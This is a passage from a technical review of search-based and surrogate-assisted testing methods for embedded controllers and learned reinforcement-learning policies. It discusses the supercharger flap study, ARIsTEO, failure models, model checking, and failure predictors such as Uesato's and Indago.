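*EE*ᵢ = [*F*(*x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ + Δ, …, *x*₈) − *F*(*x*₁, …, *x*₈)] / Δ.

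Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, describe these effects as incremental ratios. The flap study records the difference in the score without dividing it by Δ. This does not affect the ranking as long as Δ is the same for every dimension.

The study uses a step of Δ = 0.556 and *r* = 20 starting configurations. The step has to be a fraction of each dimension's range, because Cal5 only goes from 0 to 0.05. If Cal5 starts at 0.010, one step takes it to about 0.038. Each starting configuration needs one simulation unchanged and one for each changed dimension. That makes 20 × 9 = 180 simulations, which take about an hour and a half, and all three scores can come from the same runs.

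The method then calculates the mean and standard deviation of the 20 effects for each dimension. It needs both because positive and negative effects can cancel out in the mean. For example, if the tester raises the final position, a flap that started near 0 has further to travel and may overshoot more, while a flap that started near 1 has a shorter move and may overshoot less. If ten effects are +0.04 and ten are −0.04, the mean is zero, but the standard deviation of 0.041 shows that the final position matters.

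A dimension is therefore unimportant only if both the mean and the standard deviation are close to zero. A large mean with a small standard deviation indicates that the dimension has much the same effect everywhere, while a large standard deviation indicates that the effect depends on the starting point. Documentation by CEA, the French atomic energy commission, also describes a revised measure, the mean of the absolute effects, which prevents positive and negative effects from canceling.

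In an example plot for stability, Cal1, Cal2, Cal4 and Cal6 are close to zero on both measures, which leaves Cal3, Cal5 and the two positions as the dimensions that matter. The same three dimensions mattered for smoothness as for responsiveness. Ten repetitions of the analysis gave consistent results.

Consistent results do not rule out a rare effect, though. Suppose Cal1 affected the overshoot only for certain combinations of the other numbers, which make up 1 percent of the space. All 20 starting configurations would miss these combinations with a probability of 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. Most repetitions would then show Cal1 as unimportant, even though it affects the overshoot in that 1 percent of the space.

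The study reduces this risk by keeping all eight dimensions in the search and using the analysis only to decide how to spread the exploration tests. Adaptive random search generates several random configurations, measures the distance from each to the nearest earlier test, and runs the one with the greatest distance. The distance includes only the important dimensions, and the others can take any value. Suppose two dimensions are important and the earlier tests are at (0.2, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.7). A candidate at (0.3, 0.3) is only 0.1 from its nearest neighbour, while one at (0.2, 0.9) is 0.6 away, so the search runs the second.

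The published distance formula uses the parameters' raw values. A difference in Cal5 cannot exceed 0.05, so it would add little to the distance compared with a difference in position. Anyone reusing the formula should first rescale all dimensions to the same range.

### Partitioning with a regression tree

A regression tree then uses the scores from the exploration tests to divide the space into partitions. It makes the cut, along any dimension, that leaves the scores within each side as similar as possible, then cuts the resulting parts in the same way. The tree places its cuts where the scores change, whereas Part-X, described above, cuts its boxes into equal parts along a random dimension.

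The study prints an example for the stability score with 1,000 tests and an overall mean of 0.0078:

| Tests to be split | Dimension and value | Higher-scoring part | Lower-scoring part |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 1,000 | final position, 0.43306 | 426 tests, mean 0.0103 | 574 tests, mean 0.0060 |
| the 426 | Cal5, 0.020847 | 182 tests, mean 0.0135 | 244 tests, mean 0.0080 |
| the 574 | initial position, 0.64679 | 201 tests, mean 0.0082 | 373 tests, mean 0.0048 |
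| the 201 | Cal5, 0.014827 | 70 tests, mean 0.0107 | 131 tests, mean 0.0068 |

The 426 tests in the first row have final positions below 0.43306. The tree ends in five partitions, also called leaves, and the search goes to the one with the highest mean, which contains 182 tests. (According to the study, this leaf has Cal5 values above 0.020847. The counts fit the opposite side better, because evenly spread tests would put about 248 of the 426 above that value.)

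An engineer can read these splits as simple rules about positions and calibration, which is an advantage over a list of failing tests. But this small tree describes the scores only roughly. Its five leaves account for about 41 percent of the variance in the original 1,000 scores, and in the chosen leaf the standard deviation is still 39 percent of the mean. For the actual experiments, Matinnejad and colleagues grew the trees until this ratio was below 10 percent in every leaf.

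Choosing the partition with the highest mean overshoot can miss a narrow spike elsewhere. Suppose every configuration in partition A overshoots by about 0.20, while those in B overshoot by 0.10, except in a pocket that fills a thousandth of B and overshoots by 0.35. There is an 82 percent chance that 200 tests in B all miss the pocket, in which case the search goes to A and never finds the worst case. Even if one test hits the pocket, the mean of B rises only from 0.100 to about 0.101, still well below that of A.

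Growing the tree further helps in the second case. The single high score raises B's standard deviation to 17 percent of its mean, so the tree has to split B again and may isolate the pocket, but this cannot help if no test landed in the pocket. The highest mean is a reasonable way to choose a high-risk region, but it is unreliable for finding the single worst configuration. Because the study searches for the worst case within the chosen partition, it finds the worst case in a generally bad area, which may not be the worst overall.

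### When the search can skip a simulation

Inside the chosen partition, a surrogate model predicts the score from the eight numbers. Each surrogate is trained on 200 tests from the partition. If the exploration supplied fewer, extra simulations make up the difference. Another 50 random tests are used to measure the surrogate's accuracy.

Matinnejad and colleagues compared four simple formulas: a linear one, one that multiplies powers of the inputs, and polynomials of degree two and three. The cubic polynomial was the most accurate for all three objectives. It has the form

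*F̂*(*v*₁, …, *v*₈) = β₀ + Σ (βᵢ₁*v*ᵢ + βᵢ₂*v*ᵢ² + βᵢ₃*v*ᵢ³),

and a statistical procedure leaves out terms that do not improve the fit. The formula contains no products of different inputs, so within a partition the predicted effect of Cal5 is the same for every final position. This is easier to justify in a small partition than across the whole space.

For smoothness and responsiveness, the cubic surrogates explained at least 85 percent of the variance in the training scores, and their average error on new tests was 2.5 percent or less. For stability, they explained 54 percent, with an average error of 17 percent. Spreading the exploration tests along the important dimensions made the predictions significantly more accurate for smoothness and responsiveness, but not for stability. Both versions of the exploration used 2,000 simulations, excluding those for the sensitivity analysis.

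The surrogate also gives an error margin for each prediction at a chosen confidence level. At 95 percent confidence, the true score should lie within the margin in 95 of 100 cases. Hill climbing with this surrogate works as follows:

1. Start from the highest-scoring test so far in the partition.
2. Shift each of the eight numbers by a small random amount to get a new candidate.
3. Predict the candidate's score and add the error margin. If the best score so far is at least as high as this upper limit, discard the candidate without simulating it.
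4. Otherwise run the simulation and retrain the surrogate with the result. If the simulated score beats the best so far, continue from the new configuration.

Suppose the best overshoot so far is 0.230. For the first candidate, the surrogate predicts 0.221 with a margin of 0.005. The upper limit is 0.226, so the candidate probably won't exceed 0.230, and the search skips the simulation. For the second candidate, the surrogate predicts 0.228 with the same margin. The upper limit of 0.233 is above 0.230, so the simulation runs. The search moves to this candidate if the simulation returns 0.232, but stays where it is if the result is 0.227. Even then, the surrogate gains another training example.

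The search also simulates candidates that the surrogate predicts will beat the current best, because only a simulated score can become the new best. For example, it simulates a candidate with a predicted score of 0.240 and a margin of 0.005, even though the lower limit of that prediction is already better than the current best.

A higher confidence level makes the search skip fewer candidates. Suppose a prediction of 0.224 has a standard error of 0.004. The margin is about 0.005 at 80 percent confidence and 0.008 at 95 percent, so the upper limits are 0.229 and 0.232. If the best score so far is 0.230, the search skips this candidate at 80 percent confidence and simulates it at 95 percent. If the margins are accurate, a candidate skipped at 80 percent confidence has at most a 10 percent chance of beating the best score, because half of the 20 percent probability outside the interval lies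 below it. But the margins assume that a cubic polynomial describes the partition well, and a narrow spike between the training tests would violate that assumption.

### Costs and results

Each simulation covers two seconds of flap movement and took 31 seconds on a small rented Amazon machine. A prediction took less than 5 milliseconds and retraining about 2 seconds. In a 3,000-second search, ordinary hill climbing can therefore run about 97 simulations, and hill climbing with a surrogate about 91. The surrogate saves time only by filtering out poor candidates before they are simulated.

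Matinnejad and colleagues ran the surrogate-assisted search at confidence levels of 80, 90 and 95 percent and compared it with ordinary hill climbing in the same partitions. They ran each of the 12 combinations of method and objective 30 times, for a total of 300 hours of searching.

In the responsiveness test, the surrogate-assisted search had found a response time of 167 milliseconds on average after 300 seconds, compared with 163 milliseconds for ordinary hill climbing. The difference was small, but hill climbing needed about 2,500 seconds to catch up, so the surrogate made the search about eight times faster.

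**Smoothness.** With 80 percent confidence, the surrogate-assisted search reached a median overshoot or undershoot of 23.4 percent of the flap's full travel after 2,500 seconds. Ordinary hill climbing reached 22.3 percent after 3,000 seconds and had not improved by 5,000 seconds. A difference of one percentage point can matter because a flap that moves slightly too far hits other parts, makes noise and damages the hardware over time.

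**Stability.** The surrogate made no noticeable difference. All versions ended with a deviation of about 0.022, differing by only a few ten-thousandths. At this level, a prediction error of 17 percent is almost 0.004, roughly ten times those differences. Almost every candidate's upper limit was therefore above the best score so far, and the search had to simulate nearly all of them. With such a poor surrogate, the method becomes ordinary hill climbing with a little extra computation for retraining.

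The eightfold speed-up applies only to the final search and shortens the whole campaign by 2,200 seconds, or a little over half an hour. Exploring the space took 2,000 simulations, or about 17 hours of computing time, and the sensitivity analysis took another hour and a half. But the same exploration is used for all three objectives, and its tests can run on several machines at once, whereas each step of a hill climb depends on the previous one.

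The study also compares the worst cases it found with those from the heatmap method and from manual testing:

| Requirement | Manual tests | Heatmap method, fixed calibration | Search including calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability: deviation from target | none found | none found | 2.2% |
| Smoothness: overshoot or undershoot | 5% | 20% | 24% |
| Responsiveness: response time | 50 ms | 80 ms | 170 ms |

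The 80-millisecond figure is doubtful because the heatmap article by Matinnejad and colleagues reports a response time of 150 milliseconds for the same controller. Matinnejad's doctoral thesis, *Automated Testing of Simulink/Stateflow Models in the Automotive Domain* (2016), contains both figures in different chapters. If 150 milliseconds is correct, including the calibration parameters added only 20 milliseconds to the worst response time instead of 90.

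The search algorithms were also compared on unequal terms, because the new search could vary six parameters that the others held fixed. If the allowed ranges include the fixed calibration, the worst case in the larger space must be at least as bad as in the smaller one. The table shows that calibration affects whether the controller meets its requirements, and that testing one calibration can make the controller look safer than it is. It does not show how much of the difference came from the sensitivity analysis, the tree or the surrogate. Only the surrogate was tested directly for its effect on the final search, and nobody ran an equal number of purely random tests over the eight dimensions for comparison.

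Some of these worst cases might not occur in a real car. The ranges limit each of the six calibration parameters separately, but an engineer sets them together to suit the hardware, so the ranges may include combinations that no competent engineer would choose. A violation at such a combination would show that a bad calibration is possible, which is useful to know, but it would not be a defect in a properly calibrated car.

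All these results come from a single controller. The 30 repetitions measure how much the outcome depends on chance in the search, but not how it would change with another controller, another plant or other requirements. Even within this study, the surrogate helped with only two of the three objectives. The heatmap article included a second system, a simple motor controller with 21 blocks, but each of its simulations takes only 50 milliseconds. The surrogate would not be worthwhile for such a system, since retraining it takes as long as 40 simulations.

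*Failure models for testing continuous controllers* (2016), by other researchers, extends the heatmap method beyond a single step from one position to another and adds requirements such as steadiness. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing*, by Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues (2023), reports replications on other industrial models, which are discussed later with the comparisons of methods.

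### Applying the method to a learned policy

None of the steps requires the controller's formula, so a tester could spread configurations over the space, build a tree from the scores and search the worst partition in the same way if the controller were a neural network. The rule for skipping simulations would also work with any surrogate that provides a reliable error margin. But a learned policy may lack several features that made the flap controller easy to test.

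The sensitivity analysis depends on a graded score. The flap always produces a curve that the tester can measure, even when it behaves well. Suppose instead that a tester of a parking policy records only success or failure, and the policy fails once in 1,000 episodes. There would be an 84 percent chance that the 180 runs of the sensitivity analysis contain no failure. Every elementary effect would then be zero, and all dimensions would look equally unimportant. The tester would need a score that also varies among successful episodes, such as the smallest distance to another car.

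Another is the small number of continuous parameters. The flap has eight, and three or four of them mattered for each objective. In the parking task, one of the 24 numbers is the target slot. A step of 0.556 of its range would move the target from slot 4 to about slot 15, which is a different location rather than a larger amount of something. If that slot already held a parked car, the new configuration would be invalid. The effect of a parked car in slot 5 depends almost entirely on whether the target is nearby, so a tester can learn little about which combinations are dangerous by ranking single dimensions.

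For the driving task with 66 numbers, the same analysis would take 20 × 67 = 1,340 episodes, or about seven and a half hours at 20 seconds each. Running each configuration ten times, to allow for variation in the simulator's results, would take about three days. The flap study avoids these repeated runs by treating each score as a fixed function of the configuration.

A smooth response may be the hardest condition to meet. Delphi's engineers expected neighbouring regions of the heatmap to have similar shades, and regarded a sharp contrast as a sign of an abnormality in the controller. For a learned policy, a sharp contrast may be normal. A small change in the starting position can make a car pass an obstacle on the left instead of the right, and the smallest distance to the obstacle may then drop suddenly from safe to dangerous.

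A cubic polynomial cannot reproduce such a jump. If the training tests include both sides of the jump, the error margin may become so wide that the search skips almost nothing, as happened with the stability score. If they all come from the safe side, the margin may be much too narrow, and the search will skip failing configurations without any warning. The regression tree handles jumps better because it gives each partition its own mean and can place a cut where the score changes, but it also needs tests on both sides.

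## Case studies of other embedded controllers and physical hardware

The flap study built its regression tree once, from the exploration tests, and then searched only one leaf. Later studies of driver assistance, satellites and aircraft retrained their models during the search, so new results could correct an early mistake about where the high-risk region is.

### Driver assistance and the retrained tree

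Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested industrial driver-assistance systems in two studies, published in 2016 and 2018. Such systems warn the driver or brake, for instance when a pedestrian steps into the road. Nejati and colleagues explain in their 2023 review of surrogate-assisted testing that the two studies used surrogates for different purposes.

The 2016 study combines multi-objective search with neural networks, using a surrogate to predict scores and save simulation time. Multi-objective search keeps several scores separate instead of adding them up. With two scores, such as distance and speed in the valet-parking study, the search keeps a scenario unless another is at least as dangerous on both and more dangerous on one.

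The 2018 study uses a decision tree to choose where to generate new scenarios. As a made-up example, suppose the search has simulated 200 scenarios and 20 of them were critical. The tree first splits them by the car's speed, and 17 of the critical scenarios are among the 80 with a speed above 50 km/h. It then splits those 80 by the pedestrian's starting distance, and 15 of the 17 are among the 30 with a distance below 20 metres. Half of these 30 scenarios are critical, compared with a tenth overall, so the search generates its next scenarios within these limits. It then retrains the tree with the new results, which may shift the limits to 45 km/h and 25 metres.

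As in the flap study, the tree cannot isolate a high-risk region that no test has hit. Retraining helps little with this, because the new scenarios come from the leaf the search has already found.

### ARIsTEO and the satellite

Some systems need a surrogate even for a short search. Nejati and colleagues report that simulating 24 hours of a satellite model's behaviour takes about 84 minutes on average. At that rate, a hill climb with 100 simulations would take almost six days.

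Menghi and colleagues developed ARIsTEO for such systems in 2020 and tried it on the satellite and on a public set of Simulink models. It works in a loop:

1. Run the original system on some inputs, record its outputs and fit a cheap model that imitates them.
2. Search the cheap model for an input that violates the requirement.
3. Run this input on the original system. If the violation also occurs there, report it and stop.
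4. If not, add the new result to the data, refit the cheap model and search again.

Each polynomial in the flap study predicts one score, so each objective needs its own polynomial. ARIsTEO uses a model that takes little compute to run and imitates the system itself, so a tester can calculate scores for different requirements from its outputs.

Refinement mainly corrects false alarms, and exposing each one takes an 84-minute run. As with other surrogates, the search misses a dangerous input that the surrogate predicts is safe, unless a nearby test corrects the error.

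### Failure models and spurious failures

A region may also be full of failures that are not the controller's fault. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (Jodat, Chandar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an autopilot that must bring a propeller aircraft to a desired altitude within 500 seconds. In some tests, the pilot's inputs point the nose down and keep the throttle almost closed, so the aircraft cannot climb whatever the autopilot does. Jodat and colleagues call such failures spurious because the test violates an assumption about the system's environment. Blocked slots cause the same problem in the parking task, but the developers knew those validity constraints in advance.

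A failure model is a set of rules over the input variables that predicts which tests fail. One rule for the autopilot predicts a failure if, for the first 300 seconds, the pitch wheel is at −28 or lower and the throttle at 0.1 or lower.

To learn such rules, the method needs many tests with known verdicts. It uses half of its budget on an initial set, which it balances by adding tests similar to those with the rarer verdict. It then trains seven kinds of surrogate to predict a score that is negative for a failing test, and uses the one with the smallest average error. For each new random test, it compares the predicted score with this error. If the error is 2, the method records a test with a predicted score of 8 as a pass without simulating it. If the predicted score is −1, the true score could be anywhere from −3 to 1, so the method runs the test and retrains the surrogates.

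The method skips simulating tests whose verdict seems clear, whereas the search in the flap study skips candidates that probably can't beat the worst case so far. This method's simulations therefore concentrate near the border between passing and failing, like those of Part-X. On 12 fast-running test problems, only about 1.4 percent of the recorded verdicts were wrong, although the average error doesn't guarantee that any single prediction is accurate.

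Jodat and colleagues evaluated the rules on 16 requirements. Fifteen came from Simulink models published by the aerospace company Lockheed Martin, including the autopilot, which takes about half a minute per run. The other came from a network router that divides bandwidth among eight classes of traffic and takes 4.5 minutes per run.

On average, the failure models correctly predicted whether a random test would pass or fail in 83 percent of cases. They identified 88 percent of the failing tests, but 28 percent of the tests they predicted to fail passed. Rules learned from randomly chosen tests alone did worse. They identified 83 percent of the failing tests, and 43 percent of the tests they predicted to fail passed.

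An accuracy of 83 percent is informative only when failures are fairly common. For a policy that fails once in 1,000 episodes, a model that always predicts success would be 99.9 percent accurate but useless for finding failures. Jodat and colleagues left out six of Lockheed Martin's eleven models because their requirements either never failed or always failed. The evaluation therefore doesn't show how well the method would describe a very small high-risk region.

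To find spurious failures, they selected the rules for which every matching test in the data had failed. This gave 56 rules for the autopilot's three requirements and seven for the router. Using the aircraft's handbook, they confirmed that 47 of the 56 described impossible tasks. The other nine may describe real faults or assumptions that are not in the handbook.

A network engineer with more than 25 years of experience approved all seven router rules. One rule predicts poor quality when three traffic classes together use more than 75 percent of their combined maximum. The engineer said he could not have worked out this limit from experience, and the source code confirmed that these classes have priority over the others. The initial tests alone would have produced two of the seven router rules and none of the 47 autopilot rules.

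The method finds rules describing conditions under which the system always fails, but someone who knows the environment has to decide whether a better controller would succeed under those conditions. If they wrongly dismiss a rule as spurious, they will exclude every real fault in the region it covers.

### Turning a written requirement into a score

Part-X, ARIsTEO and the failure models need a graded score for each requirement. Engineers can generate this score automatically if they write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how signals should behave over time.

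*Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions* (Formica, Fan and Menghi, 2022) uses the requirement that a car's speed stay below 120 mph for the first 20 seconds. The score is 120 minus the car's highest speed in mph during that time. A car that peaks at 112 mph scores 8, and one that peaks at 123 mph scores −3.

Other requirements follow similar rules. "Always" takes the minimum over time and "eventually" the maximum, while "and" takes the smaller of two scores and "or" the larger. Suppose a controller must come within 0.01 of its target at some point and then stay there. The score is

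max over *t* of [min over *t*′ ≥ *t* of (0.01 − |actual(*t*′) − desired(*t*′)|)].

The inner minimum finds the worst deviation after time *t*, and the outer maximum picks the most favourable *t*.

An automatic score contains no engineering knowledge beyond the requirement. For the speed limit, an engineer knows that heavy throttle and light braking are the likeliest way to break it. Formica and colleagues therefore built ATheNA, which combines an automatic score *f*ₐ with a manual score *f*ₘ:

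*f* = *p* · *f*ₐ + (1 − *p*) · *f*ₘ,

where *p* is between 0 and 1 and the search looks for low values. In their example, *f*ₘ is the average braking minus the average throttle. The combined score can guide the search, but it can't replace the oracle. With *p* = 0.5, an average throttle of 90, no braking and a top speed of 112 mph, *f* is −41 although the car kept to the limit.

On 39 combinations of requirements and input ranges, ATheNA produced more failing tests than S-TaLiRo, a widely used falsification tool. The increase was 7.9 or 11.9 percent, depending on how ATheNA combined the scores. ATheNA also found a violation in each of two larger models, a control system for an electric car and a mechanical ventilator. The benefit depends on the engineer's judgement, because a misleading manual score can draw the search away from the failures.

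### What model testing and model checking each found

Unlike a search over scores, model checking can prove that a requirement holds. It translates the model and the requirement into logic and uses a solver to look for a counterexample. *Evaluating Model Testing and Model Checking for Finding Requirements Violations* (Nejati, Gaaloul and colleagues, 2019) compared the two methods on 11 Simulink models from an aerospace company. The company had planted faults in the models based on mistakes it had often seen.

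The testing used hill climbing with 150 steps, repeated 30 times for each of the 92 requirements. The model checking used the commercial tool QVTrace.

| Model | Requirements | Violations found by testing | Violations found by model checking | Requirements proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two connected water tanks | 32 | 11 | 3 | 19 |
| State machine for autopilot takeover | 13 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Autopilot | 11 | 5 | could not translate | – |
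| PID regulator | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Neural network predictor | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Six other models | 24 | 8 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 92 | 40 | 23 | 41 |

Testing found all 23 violations that the model checker QVTrace found, and 17 more. Five of the 17 were in the autopilot, whose continuous equations QVTrace could not translate. In the other 12 cases, QVTrace could check the model only for a limited number of time steps. For the water tanks, it reached at most 260 steps, but the violations it missed appeared after roughly 500 to 1,000 steps.

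A single search can be less reliable than the totals suggest. For the state machine, the search found the six violations in 12, 9, 6, 4, 1 and 1 of 30 runs, respectively. One run per requirement would have found only about one of the six on average, whereas QVTrace found them all, in an average of 0.18 seconds each. A likely reason is that a true-or-false signal gives the same score until it flips, so the hill climb has no slope to follow.

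Nejati and colleagues recommend starting with model checking and then testing the requirements it leaves undecided. Model checking took 0.63 seconds on average to prove a requirement, while a single testing run with hill climbing took almost six minutes. Together, the two methods settled 81 of the 92 requirements.

Both requirements of the neural network predictor, the only learned component in the set, were among the 11 that neither QVTrace nor the searches settled. The predictor was a small network with two inputs and two hidden layers. QVTrace stopped without a result after 33 minutes on one requirement and 14 minutes on the other, and the searches found no violation of either.

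### Neural controllers in Simulink benchmarks

In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, Song, Lyu and colleagues (2021) took nine Simulink systems with conventional controllers and trained whole replacement controllers by reinforcement learning. They then compared the two versions by running the falsification tools S-TaLiRo and Breach on both. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* describes these tools as the field's two benchmark standards.

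Each tool used two search algorithms to look for a violation of the system's main safety limit. Each algorithm had 30 trials of up to 300 simulations per controller. The table shows the number of successful trials for four of the systems. DDPG, TD3, PPO and A2C are reinforcement learning algorithms.

| System | Controller | Nelder–Mead (Breach) | CMA-ES (Breach) | Simulated annealing (S-TaLiRo) | SOAR (S-TaLiRo) |
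|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | conventional | 3 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Cruise control | DDPG | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cruise control | TD3 | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane keeping | conventional | 30 | 27 | 24 | 30 |
| Lane keeping | DDPG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane keeping | PPO | 30 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Fuel control | conventional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Fuel control | DDPG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control | PPO | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
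| Fuel control | A2C | 30 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Chemical reactor | conventional | 28 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Chemical reactor | DDPG, PPO and TD3, each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Song and colleagues conclude that existing falsification methods are not effective enough for learned controllers. The searches' failure to find violations in the reactor's learned controllers does not establish this on its own, because those controllers may be safer than the conventional one and have no violations to find. In another of the nine systems, a steam condenser, the conventional controller oscillated and broke its limit in the first simulation. The learned controllers gave a steady signal, and no search found a violation in them.

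The fuel controller trained with PPO is better evidence. Nelder–Mead found a violation in every trial, after about seven simulations on average, but the two S-TaLiRo algorithms found none in their 60 trials, which totaled 18,000 simulations. For the conventional fuel controller, only the S-TaLiRo algorithms found a violation. A tester who relied on one tool would therefore have passed one of these two controllers by mistake.

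The training algorithm also made a large difference. In lane keeping, nearly every search found a failure in the PPO controller, but none found one in the DDPG controller for the same car. A test result for one learned controller is therefore weak evidence about another, even when both do the same job in the same simulator.

Replacing a controller can also remove protections that engineers built into the old one. A conventional design often contains a saturation block, which caps commands at a fixed limit. Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers*, examined 31 conventional and 31 AI-enabled controllers and found that such blocks were largely missing from the AI-enabled ones, although the practitioners they surveyed still expected them.

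*Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2025), their earlier comparison of eight systems, found similar numbers of such blocks in the conventional and learned versions. But it counted blocks in the whole model, whereas the 2026 study looked only at the controller. The whole model includes the plant, where physical limits remain whichever controller is used.

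Without a saturation block, the limit holds only if the policy learned to stay within it during training. A tester can treat the limit as another requirement and search for inputs that violate it, with the distance between the command and the limit as a natural score.

### How often simulated failures recurred on hardware

A violation in Simulink may come from an inaccurate plant model rather than a faulty controller. To check this for the supercharger flap, Delphi's engineers reran the 15 worst-case tests from the heatmap study on a hardware-in-the-loop rig.

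Matinnejad and colleagues report these results:

| Requirement | Tests | Verdict in simulation | Verdict on the rig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness and normalised smoothness | 6 | violation | violation in all 6 |
| Responsiveness | 3 | violation | no violation |
| Liveness and stability | 6 | acceptable | acceptable in all 6 |

Six of the nine simulated violations therefore recurred. If the nine tests were independent, the 95 percent interval for the recurrence rate would run from about 30 to 93 percent. But whether a violation recurred depended entirely on which requirement was violated, which suggests that the results for each requirement share a cause. Matinnejad and colleagues attribute the three false alarms to simplifications in the plant model, and one such simplification could explain all three. The study is better evidence that the simulation predicted overshoot violations correctly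 and response-time violations incorrectly than it is of a general recurrence rate of two in three.

This also affects how to read the later supercharger study, where the surrogate saved the most time in searches for slow responses. Those searches used simulations of the same flap, so an efficient search can quickly find a failure that the hardware doesn't have.

Overshoots that recur on the rig do not prove that the controller is faulty. The engineers found no defect in the controller model that would explain the six overshoots. They suspected the calibration parameters, which the heatmap study had kept fixed, and expected the overshoots to disappear with values from real cars.

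The opposite error, a test that passes in simulation but fails on hardware, is more dangerous because testers rarely rerun tests that passed. Here the engineers reran six on the rig, and all six passed again. These were the worst cases the search had found for liveness and stability, so the agreement is more reassuring than it would be for six easy tests. But six is a very small number of tests. Even if they were a random sample of the tests that passed in simulation, the result would be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 39 percent on the rig.

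## Simulator experiments that predict failure from the configuration

In the industrial studies, testers ran simulations specifically to train the surrogates. If a policy was trained by reinforcement learning, a tester can instead train a classifier on the configurations and their results already in the training log, as in the parking example in the first section.

### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

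Uesato and colleagues used this idea in 2018 because their humanoid policy rarely fails. Running it for 300,000 test episodes would produce only two or three failures, far too few to train a classifier. Earlier versions of the policy fail much more often, and their failures are already in the log.

Each training example consists of a configuration, its result and two numbers that describe the version of the policy: how far its training had progressed, and how much random noise training added to its actions. Uesato and colleagues leave out the beginning of the policy's training, when the policy fails very often, and keep the last 150,000 of about 270,000 driving episodes and the last 200,000 of about 275,000 humanoid episodes.

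A simplified case shows why weaker versions can help. Suppose the failure probability is a product,

*f*(*x*, θ) = *g*(*x*) · *h*(θ),

where *g* depends only on the configuration *x* and *h* only on the version θ. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the final one, it supplies 100 times as many examples of failure per episode, and the predictor learns *g* about 100 times faster. The predictor may still get *h* badly wrong for the final version, which hardly ever fails. But this error multiplies all predictions for that version by the same factor, so the ranking of configurations stays the same. The error also cancels out of the importance sampling described earlier.

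If the final policy fails in ways that no earlier version did, the logs of earlier versions contain no evidence of those failures. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) found that the failures of different policies occur both in blocks of neighbouring configurations and at isolated points. Their method looks for blocks by testing the hardest tasks first, such as a pole-balancing task that starts at high speed, and for isolated points by spreading tests evenly. A block that exists because the task is hard there should appear in the logs of most versions. An isolated point may be peculiar to one version, and a predictor trained on the other versions' logs would then probably rank its risk of failure low.

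### How much testing the predictor saved

Uesato and colleagues tried the method on two tasks, with five policies for each. In the driving task, a car in a racing simulator must not hit a wall. In the humanoid task, a simulated body must stay standing, and the episode fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres. The starting poses come from successful runs of another policy, so every start is probably feasible.

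In these experiments, the method runs the highest-ranked configuration from a random batch of 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses. The table compares the method with random testing.

| Measure | Driving: random | Driving: predictor | Saving | Humanoid: random | Humanoid: predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes until a failure (median policy) | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
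| Time until a failure, including predictor training | 2.7 hours | 6 minutes | 27 times | 77 hours | 76 minutes | 61 times |
| Episodes for a usable estimate of the failure rate | 11,000 | 750 | 15 times | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The saving in time is much smaller than the saving in episodes, mostly because training the predictor took 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid. The humanoid search took only 6 minutes. A tester who looks for more failures of the same policy trains the predictor only once, so the average time saved per search grows with each search.

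The search found failures sooner when it chose from a larger batch of candidate poses. The median number of humanoid episodes until a failure fell from 173 with 1,000 candidates per test to 33 with 10,000 and 11 with 100,000. If the predictor had given its highest scores to harmless configurations, a larger batch would have made the search worse, because it would have contained more of these errors.

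Uesato and colleagues call an estimate of the failure rate usable if it falls within a factor of three of the true rate in 95 percent of attempts. They measured the true rates separately, using 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million random humanoid episodes. This check is good evidence that the predictor did not overlook a large share of the failures, because that would have made most of the estimates too low. The check could still miss a small overlooked region, because it allows errors of up to a factor of three.

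The predictor also helped choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues saved 50 versions of a humanoid policy during training and tried to find the most reliable one. After 500,000 random episodes, or about 10,000 per version, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so random testing could not rank those 36. Testing with the predictor quickly exposed the weak versions and led to a choice more than three times as reliable. Reliability went up and down during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor choice.

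### Indago: searching for the highest prediction

Indago, a tool that Biagiola and Tonella built in 2023, searches with the hill climber and genetic algorithm described in the first section, using the classifier's prediction as the objective function. This is a less crude search than drawing random candidates and keeping the best. The classifier's training data contain only each configuration and its result, not the version of the policy.

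Failures are rare in the log, so a classifier that always predicts success would be right almost every time. Indago therefore gives each example a weight of *N*/(2*n*), where *N* is the number of logged episodes and *n* is the number with the same result as that example. Excluding the first 30 percent of training, the parking log has about 6,150 episodes, including 206 failures. Each failure gets a weight of about 15 and each success about 0.5, so a mistake on a failure counts roughly 29 times as much as a mistake on a success when the classifier is trained.

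Biagiola and Tonella then tried different network sizes and different cut-offs for the early data. They chose the classifier with the highest precision, the share of predicted failures that are real, provided that it recognised at least a tenth of all failures. They measured both on logged episodes that they had held back from training:

- For parking, the precision was 24 percent, and the classifier recognised 17 percent of the failures.
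- For the walking robot, the figures were 62 and 48 percent.
- For driving, they were 25 and 12 percent.

The parking classifier missed five out of six failures. Biagiola and Tonella accept this to keep false alarms down, but missed failures matter much more to a tester who wants to map the high-risk regions.

Using the classifier's gradient to choose changes, as mentioned in the first section, is called saliency. It is a form of sensitivity analysis that calculates the partial derivative of the predicted failure probability with respect to each number in the configuration and selects the number whose derivative has the largest absolute value.

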